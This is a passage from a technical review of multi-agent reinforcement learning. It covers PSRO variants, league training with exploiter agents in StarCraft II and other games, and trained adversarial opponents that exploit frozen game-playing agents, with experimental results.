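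$$w(s)\propto\exp\bigl(\eta\,\tau\,u(s,\bar\pi)\bigr)$$

where $\tau$ is the number of rounds so far, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $u(s,\bar\pi)$ is what policy $s$ earns against the opponent's average play. If two old policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the newcomer earns a weight of 3, their shares become one third, one sixth and one half. A reset would give each of them a third.

With exact best responses, the new rule reduced exploitability in Leduc poker from 0.0142 to 0.0097, measured as a fraction of the largest possible payoff. In four-card Goofspiel, exploitability fell from 0.172 to 0.130, or to 0.113 with a discount on past results that the researchers chose after seeing the outcomes. Plain double oracle, which solves the restricted game exactly, did much better, reaching 0.0048 in Leduc poker and 0.012 in Goofspiel. The new rule is therefore useful mainly where an exact solution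 is impractical.

Virtual double oracle is also less useful when best responses are imperfect. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing a tenth of the best response's moves with random ones and, separately, by calculating an exact best response to a sample of only ten policies from the opponent's mixture. In Leduc poker and Goofspiel, the undiscounted version did worse under both conditions than the method it was meant to improve. A strong discount restored its advantage.

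The figures for ordinary online double oracle are just as informative:

| Exploitability of online double oracle | Exact best responses | A tenth of moves random | Only ten sampled opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leduc poker | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.172 | 0.208 | 0.227 |
| Liar's Dice, one five-sided die each | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.872 |

In Liar's Dice, random mistakes in the best responses made almost no difference, but an unrepresentative sample of opponents made the final agent nearly as exploitable as possible. The result for random mistakes fits the earlier finding that neural fictitious self-play tolerates random noise in its best responses. That tolerance guarantees little, because a best response can be flawless against the opponents it trained with and still lead the whole training loop to a bad result.

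In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the meta-solver. Their system, AlphaEvolve, repeatedly prompts the model to modify a program, runs the new version on four small games, and favours the versions with the lowest exploitability when choosing which to modify next. After 100 rounds with exact best responses, the meta-solver it produced was among the best three on all 18 games in the full evaluation and had the lowest exploitability on 12 of them.

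The program was complicated and some of its parts were unnecessary, so Li and colleagues reduced it to a core that subtracts the population's average payoff from each policy's payoff, adds up the differences over many steps, and weights policies in proportion to their positive totals. On a typical game outside the training set, this version was about 13 per cent less exploitable than the original. Every game had to be small enough for exact calculation, with fewer than 350,000 situations, and the best responses were perfect, so the experiment did not test the new rule with learned best responses.

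### Saving computation

Two further papers mainly make PSRO more efficient. In the standard version, each player's best response trains on its own games. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, instead record one set of games in which all players use the current mixture, and train every best response on those games. With two players, this halves the number of training games.

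The simplest version worked in Kuhn poker but stalled in Leduc. Players following the current mixture rarely visit the situations that a good counter-strategy would exploit, so the recorded games contain little evidence about them. The best remedy was to have each player follow its unfinished best response half the time while recording. This brought exploitability close to that of ordinary PSRO while still using half as many games. Going back to separate training every tenth round eliminated the remaining difference.

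Bighashdel and colleagues prove that this kind of exploration is safe up to an error of $2R\delta$, where $R$ is the range of possible payoffs and $\delta$ is how often players explore. The method worked best at $\delta=0.5$, where the error can be as large as the entire payoff range. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at that setting, and the evidence for the method is purely experimental.

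The other saving is in the games played to fill in the payoff table. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that in a four-player game with ten policies per player, filling in the newest entries at 1,000 games each takes 3.4 million games, while training one best response takes around 10,000. Their method instead uses the results of games already played during training. These results are inaccurate because the learner changes while it plays, but they are good enough for finding a weak policy to discard. The method keeps about 30 policies and removes one from the lowest Nash cluster whenever it adds a new one.

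It ran 2.6 times as fast as PSRO in Leduc poker and 1.8 times as fast in two-player Goofspiel, and the plots also show lower exploitability. In three-player Goofspiel it was 6.2 times as fast, but there Liu and colleagues could only compare ratings from matches. Discarding policies risks reducing coverage, since an agent may later need one of them. Results were worse when the program discarded policies at random or kept too few.

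None of these five papers uses well-regularised policy-gradient self-play as a baseline. They show that PSRO can be improved, but not whether the improved versions would outperform the methods that beat the original PSRO.

### Estimating exploitability in larger games

The 13-card Goofspiel results are estimates because exact calculation would take too much computation. The usual substitute is a learned best response, a trained attacker like those Timbers and colleagues used for poker and chess. Its winnings are only a lower bound on the true exploitability.

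Population exploitability is harder to estimate because the program must also find the best mixture. A poor attacker makes the estimate too low and a poor mixture makes it too high, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Adding policies can never increase population exploitability, yet Zhang and colleagues' average estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 after 76.8 million steps to 0.084 after 96 million. At least one of these figures must be wrong by 0.014 or more. Global PSRO's final lead of 0.086 over the next-best method is several times that minimum error, so the ranking is probably right, but the exact value is doubtful.

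Bighashdel and colleagues faced the same problem in simulated chases and contests with continuous movement. For each side, they trained three attackers from different random starting points, with twice the training used for PSRO's best responses, and counted only the most successful. This helps if a single attacker fails through bad luck, but not if the learning algorithm consistently misses certain strategies, because all three attackers and PSRO would miss them. An attacker that uses a different learning method is a better test.

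Such estimates can also mislead when researchers compare two agents. The agent whose weaknesses are harder to learn will look less exploitable, even if a true best response would win just as much from both.

### Harder games and human opponents

The rankings from these experiments may not carry over to games in which every best response is hard to learn. In Rudolph and colleagues' games, training takes minutes or hours. The four board games have only nine cells each, so a learner that tries moves at random soon finds most of the short sequences that matter. The algorithms therefore differ mainly in how well they balance strategies that are fairly easy to discover. In Go or StarCraft, a counter-strategy may need hundreds of coordinated moves before it earns any reward, and discovering it may be the main difficulty.

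It is hard to say which method this favours. PSRO could run even fewer rounds, which counts against it. But self-play only improves on the play it already produces, and regularisation keeps that play varied without directing it towards any particular long plan. A separate agent trained only to find weaknesses might discover such a plan, but nine-cell boards offer little opportunity to test this.

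Exact exploitability sets a limit on how well people can do against a policy. The fictitious-play policy for abrupt Dark Hex has an exploitability of 0.19, so no human could win more than about 60 per cent of games against it in the long run, taking each seat equally often. But that figure assumes an attacker who knows the policy's exact probabilities in millions of situations and calculates a perfect reply to all of them. People might fall far short of the limit, or they might get much of the way there with one simple trick. None of these experiments included human players, and two agents with the same exploitability could differ greatly in how well people do against them.

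## Population-based training and league training in large video games

In a game like StarCraft II, a counter-strategy can take thousands of decisions to carry out. Large projects search for such strategies by training many agents at the same time and assigning some of them only to find weaknesses in the others. Training a population in this parallel way comes partly from a method for tuning neural networks.

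### Copying the better agents

The small-game experiments showed that exploitability depends heavily on settings such as the entropy bonus. Researchers usually look for good settings, or hyperparameters, by running the whole training process many times. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to adjust them within a single run:

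1. Train a population of agents in parallel, each with its own random starting point and settings.
2. Every few million steps, rank the agents by their recent scores.
3. If an agent is in the bottom fifth, overwrite its network and settings with those of an agent picked at random from the top fifth.
4. Multiply each copied setting by either 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and resume training.

(They call step 3 "exploit", which is unrelated to exploiter agents.) They tested populations of 40 on 15 tasks in a simulated 3D world. The best agent's average score was 106 per cent of human performance, compared with 93 per cent when the 40 agents kept random settings throughout.

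The method is greedy because it allocates computing time to whatever currently scores well. Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and often worse results, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. Populations of 20 to 40 were large enough for their tasks.

Copying winners is riskier when agents are scored by playing one another. Suppose a population of ten has a leader that beats every agent except one specialist, which beats only the leader. The other eight agents win half their games against each other. The leader then wins 89 per cent of its games, the eight ordinary agents win 50 per cent and the specialist wins 11 per cent. Step 3 overwrites the specialist because it has the lowest score, even though it was the only opponent from which the leader could have learned to fix its weakness.

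In 2019, Jaderberg and others at DeepMind used population-based training to reach human-level play in Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Vinyals and colleagues explain that the agents competed with one another and the method adjusted the small rewards each agent received during a game. Those rewards matter because it is hard to tell from the final result of a match which of a player's many actions helped.

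### The agents in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's league keeps frozen copies of old agents, so a specialist stays available as an opponent even if it loses to nearly every other agent.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents at once, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. Over 44 days, these agents added almost 900 frozen players to the league.

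| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | To beat every opponent | To find weaknesses in the main agents | To find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% all past players, with priority for hard ones; 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | The current main agents, or older versions of them | All past players, with priority for hard ones |
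| When a frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After winning more than 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After winning more than 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the starting network | Never | After every copy | With a 25% chance after every copy |

"Self-play" here includes games between current main agents of different races. A "forgotten" opponent is an earlier main agent that the current one can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents and no strong past exploiters, the 15 per cent also goes to self-play.

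Main exploiters only have to beat main agents, so they can rely on a strategy that any other player would beat. League exploiters face a wider range of opponents, but no exploiter trains specifically against them, so they do not have to be robust either. Resetting the exploiters makes them search for new strategies instead of refining one indefinitely.

Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps a second, so a main exploiter had about 22 hours to find a weakness before its reset, while a main agent accumulated about 190 billion steps over the 44 days. By the end, an exploiter faced an opponent that had trained on almost 50 times as many steps and was still learning. A main exploiter that rarely won therefore practised against older versions of the main agents, which it had a better chance of beating.

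As in PSRO, each agent in the league trains to beat a mixture of opponents. But Vinyals and colleagues set the mixture by separate rules for each type of agent instead of solving the game described by a payoff table. Their main agents also learn continuously, whereas PSRO trains a new policy in every round.

### Playing the hardest opponents most often

Fictitious self-play draws past opponents with equal probability. In a large league this wastes most games on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time. Prioritised fictitious self-play instead draws opponent $B$ with probability

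$$\Pr(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)},$$

where $x_B$ is the learner's win rate against $B$ and the sum covers all the candidates. The usual choice is $f(x)=(1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f(x)=x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about their own strength.

With three opponents and $p=2$, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90:

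| Learner's win rate | Equal probability | Hardest first, $(1-x)^2$ | Closest match, $x(1-x)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The effect is greatest when a dangerous opponent is rare. Suppose an agent in training faces a league of 900 players. It wins 95 per cent of its games against 899 of them but only 10 per cent against the other, an exploiter. If every opponent were equally likely to be chosen, the agent would meet the exploiter in about one game in 900. With the $(1-x)^2$ weighting, it meets the exploiter in 26 per cent of its games. The extra games matter because the exploiter hardly affects the agent's average result, so an agent that only maximised its average could ignore the weakness.

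An opponent that the learner always beats gets a weight of zero and disappears from training, so the learner could forget how to beat it. To catch this, AlphaStar's training system keeps running new matches between agents and updating the win rates. If the learner starts losing to an old opponent, that opponent's weight rises.

### The league's results against its own players

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in shorter runs of 10 billion training steps, with only Protoss players and one map. The runs in this table had no exploiters. The Elo ratings come from matches against a fixed set of test agents. The last column gives an agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against, averaged over training.

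| Opponents during training | Elo | Win rate against the hardest past version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest first | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play reached almost the same Elo as the best mixture, but the self-play agent typically lost more than half its games to at least one of its predecessors. Naive self-play produces the same kind of forgetting in rock-paper-scissors. Training only against past versions largely prevented this but made learning much slower. The mixture kept both the faster learning of self-play and the resistance to forgetting.

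Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. On AlphaStar's rating scale, main agents trained with main exploiters would be expected to win about 65 per cent of games against those trained without exploiters, and main agents trained with both types would be expected to win about 76 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the full league because the 57 test agents included 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, and only one of the three versions had trained with league exploiters.

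The remaining 17 test agents also served as a separate check during the full run. Each followed one strategy that the researchers had picked by hand, such as an early attack with flying units, and none belonged to the league. The main agents improved against them as training went on. (One figure caption in the paper describes the opposite trend, apparently by mistake.) This improvement is better evidence than results against league members, since the main agents could not simply memorise replies to these opponents. But the 17 agents had learned to carry out a given strategy, not to beat AlphaStar with it. They were also trained with the same method and human replays as the league.

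Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles in the league in which each player beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. About 3,000,000 three-player cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters made up most of the league, but this explains little of the difference. If a third of the players were copies of main agents, groups of three with an exploiter would be 26 times as common as groups without one, whereas cycles with an exploiter were about 15,000 times as common as cycles without one.

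StarCraft strategies can easily form cycles in which each strategy beats the next, but the main agents almost completely avoided such cycles among themselves. When the researchers calculated an equilibrium of the whole league at different times, it gave little weight to old players. Both results show that the main agents could still beat opponents they had trained against, but neither can reveal a strategy that no agent in the league played.

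The main exploiters also became less successful as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but the remaining weaknesses may simply have become too hard to find in the roughly 22 hours each exploiter had.

### What exploiters inherit from human players

AlphaStar's agents depended on human games throughout training. Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network to imitate 971,000 replays from the top 22 per cent of players, and every agent in the league started from such a network. During reinforcement learning, the training objective penalised agents when their choices moved away from the imitation network's.

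The main agents also received plans taken from human games. Each plan combined a build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units that a player made, with a summary of everything else the player built. A main agent earned extra reward for following one of these plans in some games and was free to choose its own strategy in others.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each addition in the same short runs, again without exploiters. On their scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418.

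| Use of human games | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1400 |
| The same, plus human build orders | 1540 |

After ten billion steps of learning without human games, an agent was still weaker than the "very easy" opponent. The penalty limits what an agent can try, but it helped much more than reinforcement learning from a human starting point alone.

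Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. The first time it builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose, so reinforcement learning makes it less likely to build them again. The agent is very unlikely to find by chance the long series of actions needed before aircraft help it win. An agent trained to imitate people starts with a rough ability to build and use aircraft.

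The same is true of exploiters. They return to the imitation network when they reset, so they begin with strategies that people play and have about a day to turn one into an effective attack. This directs the league's coverage towards strategies that people could reach, which is useful for an agent that will face them. But coverage is likely to be uneven. A common human opening comes up in many of an exploiter's first games, while a rare one may hardly come up, and the data doesn't include ideas that people discovered after the replays were recorded.

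The exploiters also had less human guidance than the main agents. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that only the main agents used sampled build orders. An exploiter that lost its first few games with an unusual plan therefore had no extra reward for continuing to try it.

### How smaller leagues lose diversity

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. Their agents trained on about a thirtieth as much data per second as AlphaStar's and played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters.

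The main agent kept getting stronger, but the league became monotonous. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit. Giving each exploiter as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With shorter attempts, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and catching up became harder as the main agent improved.

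Han and colleagues therefore added exploiters that did not always have to start from the same place:

| Type of exploiter | Where a new attempt starts | Intended benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | An imitation network trained further on human games with one particular unit or strategy | Brings in a strategy that the league might not find |
| Evolutionary | The past exploiter of this type with the best results against the main agent | Develops one attack as far as possible |
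| Adaptive evolutionary | A past exploiter that wins 20 to 50 per cent of its games against the main agent and that no later exploiter has continued | Keeps several lines of attack alive |

An adaptive evolutionary exploiter goes back to its original imitation network if no past exploiter meets the condition. Han and colleagues left the purely evolutionary type out of their final league because they had found that it could add several strong but similar attackers in quick succession, which made the main agent's training unstable.

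In week-long comparisons, the exploiters in the new league used a much wider range of units, and its main agent did better than the main agent in the AlphaStar copy. The final version ran for 57 days and produced 583 agents. At the end, the main agent won more than half its games against every agent except a few of the most recent exploiters, which shows that the search was still finding weaknesses when training stopped.

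However, much of the added diversity came from the researchers. They chose the six units and strategies for the specific exploiters, including an early attack with workers. They also wrote rules that pushed the main agent towards known responses, such as producing an Overseer after seeing an opponent's Lurkers. This is an efficient way to cover strategies that experts know, but it doesn't help cover any others.

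Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) met a similar problem in simulated football. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, they trained teams of 11 players, first with PSRO and then with a league. To save time, they trained each new PSRO policy from the previous one instead of from scratch, and the resulting teams played alike. They restored some variety by rewarding different teams for different things. To save computing power, they left league exploiters out of the league, so its only exploiter trained against the newest main agent.

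### Giving exploiters a direction

In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues, another team at Tencent, tested whether AlphaStar's exploiters fail late in training because there are few weaknesses left to find. For *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, they built their own copy of AlphaStar's league and saw its exploiters gradually lose their ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that exploring the whole strategy space freely had become too difficult. Their method, ROA-Star, keeps some of the original exploiters but gives others a human build order to follow until their next reset.

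Some of these exploiters receive a build order with which the main agent already wins often. They start from a copy of the main agent and refine only that plan, which can expose mistakes in the detailed control of units. Others start from the imitation network and receive a build order that the main agent carries out badly, to find whole strategies that the main agent has neglected.

AlphaStar rewards an agent for following a build order according to how closely its finished list matches the target. An agent can therefore score well by making the common units and skipping the one building on which the strategy depends. To train agents on the neglected plans, Huang and colleagues instead rewarded each correct item only up to the first mistake, and then pushed the agent directly towards the item it had missed.

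They compared main agents after five days of training with equal computing power, measuring each agent's win rate against whichever of the other main agents was hardest for it. The win rate was 6 per cent for the AlphaStar copy, 12 per cent when the exploiters received random build orders, and 21 per cent when they received chosen ones. It therefore mattered which targets the exploiters had, not just that they had targets.

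The complete system reached 50 per cent. It also had a network that predicted what the opponent was building out of sight, and a reward for scouting that improved those predictions. Against one strategy based on Stalkers, a Protoss ground unit, these additions raised the win rate from 22 to 52 per cent even without the new exploiters. An agent can evidently lose because it notices the opponent's strategy too late, and more exploiters may not be the best remedy for that.

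After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every player in both leagues:

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against the hardest opponent | 1% | 44% |

The copy of AlphaStar won 70 per cent of its games on average but lost 99 out of 100 to at least one player. It had much less training than the original, so that result does not carry over to the original agent. But the experiment shows that exploiters can stop winning while serious weaknesses remain. ROA-Star's result is more impressive than a test against its own league would be, because about half of the players it faced came from a league it had never trained in.

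Huang and colleagues point to published replays in which strong human players easily beat AlphaStar with a "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive buildings. Vinyals and colleagues had included that strategy among the 17 they used as a check.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, tried to speed up the search by using the victim's own judgement. An ordinary exploiter may learn only at the end of a game whether it has won. A Minimax Exploiter also receives a signal after every move that does not end the game:

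$$r_t=R_t-\alpha\gamma\max_a Q_{\text{victim}}(s_{t+1},a)$$

Here $R_t$ is the game's normal reward, $Q_{\text{victim}}$ is the victim's estimate of how well it will do from the next position, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and $\alpha$ is a small weight. The exploiter gets more reward for reaching positions where the victim's estimate is low. The method shifts these rewards so that they are never positive, to keep the exploiter from collecting them indefinitely without finishing the game.

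Bairamian and colleagues tested this in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game, with a league of one main agent and one exploiter. An exploiter counted as successful once it won 85 per cent of its duels with the main agent. In 24 hours, the new method produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs, while none of the three alternatives produced more than nine in any run. The main agent trained against these exploiters won 80 per cent of its duels with the main agent trained against ordinary exploiters.

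The method can hinder coverage because the extra term penalises the exploiter for reaching positions that the victim is losing but confident of winning. An exploiter could still find such a weakness, since $\alpha$ was only 0.01 in *For Honor* and the reward for winning therefore counts for much more. But the extra term helps least with the weaknesses that the victim misjudges, and these may be the most serious ones.

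### Opponents from outside the league

Almost all the tests so far used opponents that a league had produced or that its designers had chosen. Such tests are unlikely to reveal a strategy that both the learning algorithm and the designers missed.

Recent leagues differ mainly in how they combine the two sources. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a racing agent that trained against its own past versions and 20 fixed opponents. Four of the 20 had learned only to drive fast and ignored other racers. The other 16 were checkpoints from different stages of training four agents together. Those four agents had adapted to one another and coped poorly with unfamiliar opponents, but they still gave the new agent situations it would not have met in self-play.

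*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of fixed size. When the current agent has a higher Elo rating than the weakest member, it takes that member's place. This rule has the same problem as copying winners, because a specialist with a low rating drops out even if it is the only player that beats the leader. The project also uses past versions of the agent and hand-made weak players that imitate common human faults by playing too aggressively or too cautiously. The hand-made players help the agent profit from typical mistakes, which is a different goal from having no weaknesses of its own.

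Training against learned exploiters can protect better than training against one opponent chosen in advance. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies a group that must share resources while a selfish member tries to take more than its share. Without protection, the paper's measure of exploitability is 6. Training against a fixed opponent that always claims the resource reduced it to between 1.90 and 2.24, depending on how much was lost in a conflict, and training against a growing pool of learned exploiters reduced it to between 1.20 and 1.51. Training against the fixed opponent did not teach the group when a claim was worth contesting.

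The results are much less encouraging in competitive video games when researchers train new attackers against finished agents. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) used self-play, fictitious play and double oracle to train agents for a two-against-two form of competitive Pokémon. The game is clearly non-transitive. With a single team of Pokémon, the fictitious-play agent won 83 of 100 games against a version that had started by imitating human games. That version won 83 of 100 against the double-oracle agent, which won 62 of 100 against the first agent.

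Angliss and colleagues then took the highest-rated agent from each of four training conditions, which differed in the number of teams an agent had to master. All four agents had started from imitation, and together they covered all three training methods. The attackers also started from imitation, so that they would win some games to learn from. After 3 million training steps, the attackers were winning about 100 per cent of their games against all four agents.

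None of those Pokémon agents had trained with dedicated exploiters, so the result does not show how much exploiters would have helped. The Street Fighter experiments of Li and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they included a version of AlphaStar's league. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that league training and PSRO made agents more robust than simpler methods did, but that a new attacker still won about 94 per cent of its games against the league-trained agents. That attacker used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and needed no special access to the agents' networks. The league's exploiters were therefore not enough to cover even the strategies that an ordinary learning algorithm could find. The Street Fighter league was far smaller than AlphaStar's and had no human games to learn from, so a larger one might do better.

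## Trained attackers against agents in simulated contests

In the Pokémon and Street Fighter tests, researchers froze a finished agent and trained a new opponent to beat it. Gleave and colleagues had done this earlier with simulated robots. Their experiments show in the most detail how such an attacker wins, what happens after the weakness is fixed, and why a population of opponents might be a better defence.

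### Turning the contest into a one-player problem

With the victim frozen, the attacker has an ordinary one-player learning problem. Let $s$ be the current state of the game, $a_\alpha$ the attacker's action and $a_\nu$ the victim's action, drawn from its fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. If the function $T$ gives the next state, the attacker faces

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s).$$

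The attacker doesn't know $T_\alpha$, because it doesn't know the victim's policy, but it can learn what works by playing.

Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers with PPO. An attacker received a positive reward at the end of each game it won and a negative one if it lost or drew, with no reward for intermediate behavior such as standing up or blocking. It had no access to the victim's network and could affect what the victim saw only by moving its own body. The victim was fixed, which Gleave and colleagues argue is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

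The victims came from a 2018 project by Trapit Bansal and colleagues, who had released trained agents for several physical contests:

| Contest | How to win | Number of victims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kick and Defend | The kicker must get a ball between the goalposts, and the goalkeeper must stop it while staying near the goal | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | The runner must reach a finish line, and the blocker must prevent this | 1 |
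| Sumo Humans | Remain standing after the opponent has fallen | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | The same, but with four-legged bodies | 4 |

Bansal and colleagues had trained the agents in pairs for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps, with each agent playing random old versions of its opponent. Fictitious self-play chooses opponents in much the same way, so these victims were better protected than agents trained by naive self-play. But the convergence theorem for fictitious play applies to the average of all versions, whereas each victim was a single network.

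Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers per victim from different random starting points and kept the best. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3 per cent of its victim's training.

### Winning without standing up

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86 per cent of games as the blocker, compared with 47 per cent for the normal blocker. The attacker never stood up but dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. The attackers in Kick and Defend never stood up either.

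Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests, so strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the attackers' success there. But such opponents won as many as 30 to 50 per cent of games in Kick and Defend, so some of the attackers' success in that contest may have needed no special skill.

To find out how the attacker won, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to it. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position, and left everything else alone:

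| Blocker's win rate | Runner that sees the blocker | Blinded runner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | about 1% |

Sight helps the runner against a normal blocker but badly hurts it against the attacker, so the attacker wins by affecting what the runner sees rather than by getting in its way. An ideal player would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever was unhelpful. The other contests showed a similar but less clear pattern.

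The attacker also produced unusual activity inside the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the network's activity during games against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activity was against other opponents. The activity was least probable against the attacker, but it was only slightly more probable against an opponent that moved at random, and that opponent hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass. Evidently the attacker has to find the particular unfamiliar inputs that make the victim fall, not just any unfamiliar inputs.

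Ordinary self-play has difficulty revealing this kind of weakness. Lying on the ground works badly against a runner that ignores it, and a blocker that trains against many old versions of a runner gains little from keeping a trick that works on only some of them. Leagues include main exploiters to find such tricks.

### Sumo and the number of dimensions

The attackers did less well in sumo. An attacker in Sumo Humans loses if it falls, so instead of lying on the ground it learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. Against the other two victims, the attackers won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than normal opponents did. The attackers won much less often in Sumo Ants.

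Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes. The victim's input includes 24 numbers for the opponent's joint positions in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants. More numbers give an attacker more ways to produce a combination that the victim has never learned to handle. Researchers had found a similar relationship in image classifiers.

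The sumo comparison is weak support for this because the two bodies differ in more than the number of joints. A four-legged body is also harder to knock over. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), which describes stronger attacks on the same contests, points to another difference: a victim in Sumo Ants can often force a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent. That paper's attackers won or drew about 80 per cent of these games but won fewer outright than an earlier attacker did. A low win rate in Sumo Ants may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to draw. (Gleave and colleagues changed the rule about falling in their sumo contests, so this may not fully explain their own figures.)

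*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) provides a cleaner test with a game called Simple Push. Two agents, a defender and an aggressor, move around a flat area with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Only the defender knows which one. The aggressor scores by being closer to the target than the defender is, so it has to infer the target from the defender's movements.

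Attacks on agents trained by self-play failed in the original game. Czempin and Gleave then let each agent send the other a token from a fixed set at every step. The tokens had no effect on movement or scores, and an ideal player would ignore them. The attacks succeeded with 50 or more tokens and failed with fewer than 25. Since little else about the game had changed, this is good evidence that extra inputs that an opponent controls can create a weakness even when they carry no useful information. High dimensionality isn't essential, though, because the same study found successful attackers in a simple grid game with far fewer dimensions than the robot contests.

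### Repairing the victim

Gleave and colleagues tried the obvious defence in You Shall Not Pass: they trained the victim, a runner, against its attacker. The attacker's win rate dropped from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent, but a runner trained only against the attacker no longer played well against the normal blocker. A runner that faced both opponents at random did better, although the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games against it, up from 48 per cent before the extra training.

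Neither repair stopped new attacks. Gleave and colleagues trained fresh attackers against the repaired runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the original had. They could also beat the unrepaired runner. In Go, Wang and colleagues blocked their first attack and then found another that won.

The repair did change how the attackers won. The new ones tripped the runner by lying down in its path, whereas the original won without touching it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that the runner had become harder to confuse and that repeated repairs might protect against a wider range of attackers. They suggested continually adding new attackers to a population and training each one for a long time against a fixed opponent.

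Training agents to resist an attack can weaken their normal play. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attacked teams that had learned to win small StarCraft II battles. The attackers were bystander agents that took no direct part in the fighting and earned rewards when the victims suffered damage or delays. In one battle, the victims' win rate fell from 95 per cent to zero. Retraining the victims against the attackers raised their win rate under attack to 80 per cent but reduced it to 35 per cent when no attackers were present.

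Peng and colleagues also tried PATROL, an existing defence that uses game theory to balance resistance to attack against normal performance. In a one-against-one battle, victims with this defence won 82 per cent of games under attack. Their win rate fell to 38 per cent after the attackers had retrained and a different number of them were on the map. PATROL's theory covers only two-player zero-sum games, which this was not, so the experiment tested PATROL outside the conditions it was designed for.

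### A population as the defence

Czempin and Gleave tested whether training against several opponents protects an agent better than training against one. They trained a main agent against $n$ opponents with identical networks and goals but different random starting points. The opponents and the main agent took turns training. Each opponent learned to beat the fixed main agent, and the main agent learned to beat all of them. They then froze the main agent and trained new attackers against it. For most conditions, they trained five main agents and three attackers against each.

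This is simpler than PSRO or a league because it has no meta-solver, no exploiters with special goals and no rule that makes the opponents differ. Czempin and Gleave kept it close to self-play so that the number of opponents would be the main difference between the conditions.

Czempin and Gleave used two games, Laser Tag and Simple Push with 50 tokens. Lanctot and colleagues had used Laser Tag to show that agents do badly with unfamiliar partners. Czempin and Gleave also deducted a point from the tagged agent, which makes the game zero-sum, so an attacker with a positive score is beating its victim. In Simple Push, they defended only the aggressor because self-play had already made the defender fairly hard to attack.

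| | Laser Tag | Simple Push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponents in the population | 20, 40, 60 or 80 | 2, 4, 8 or 16 |
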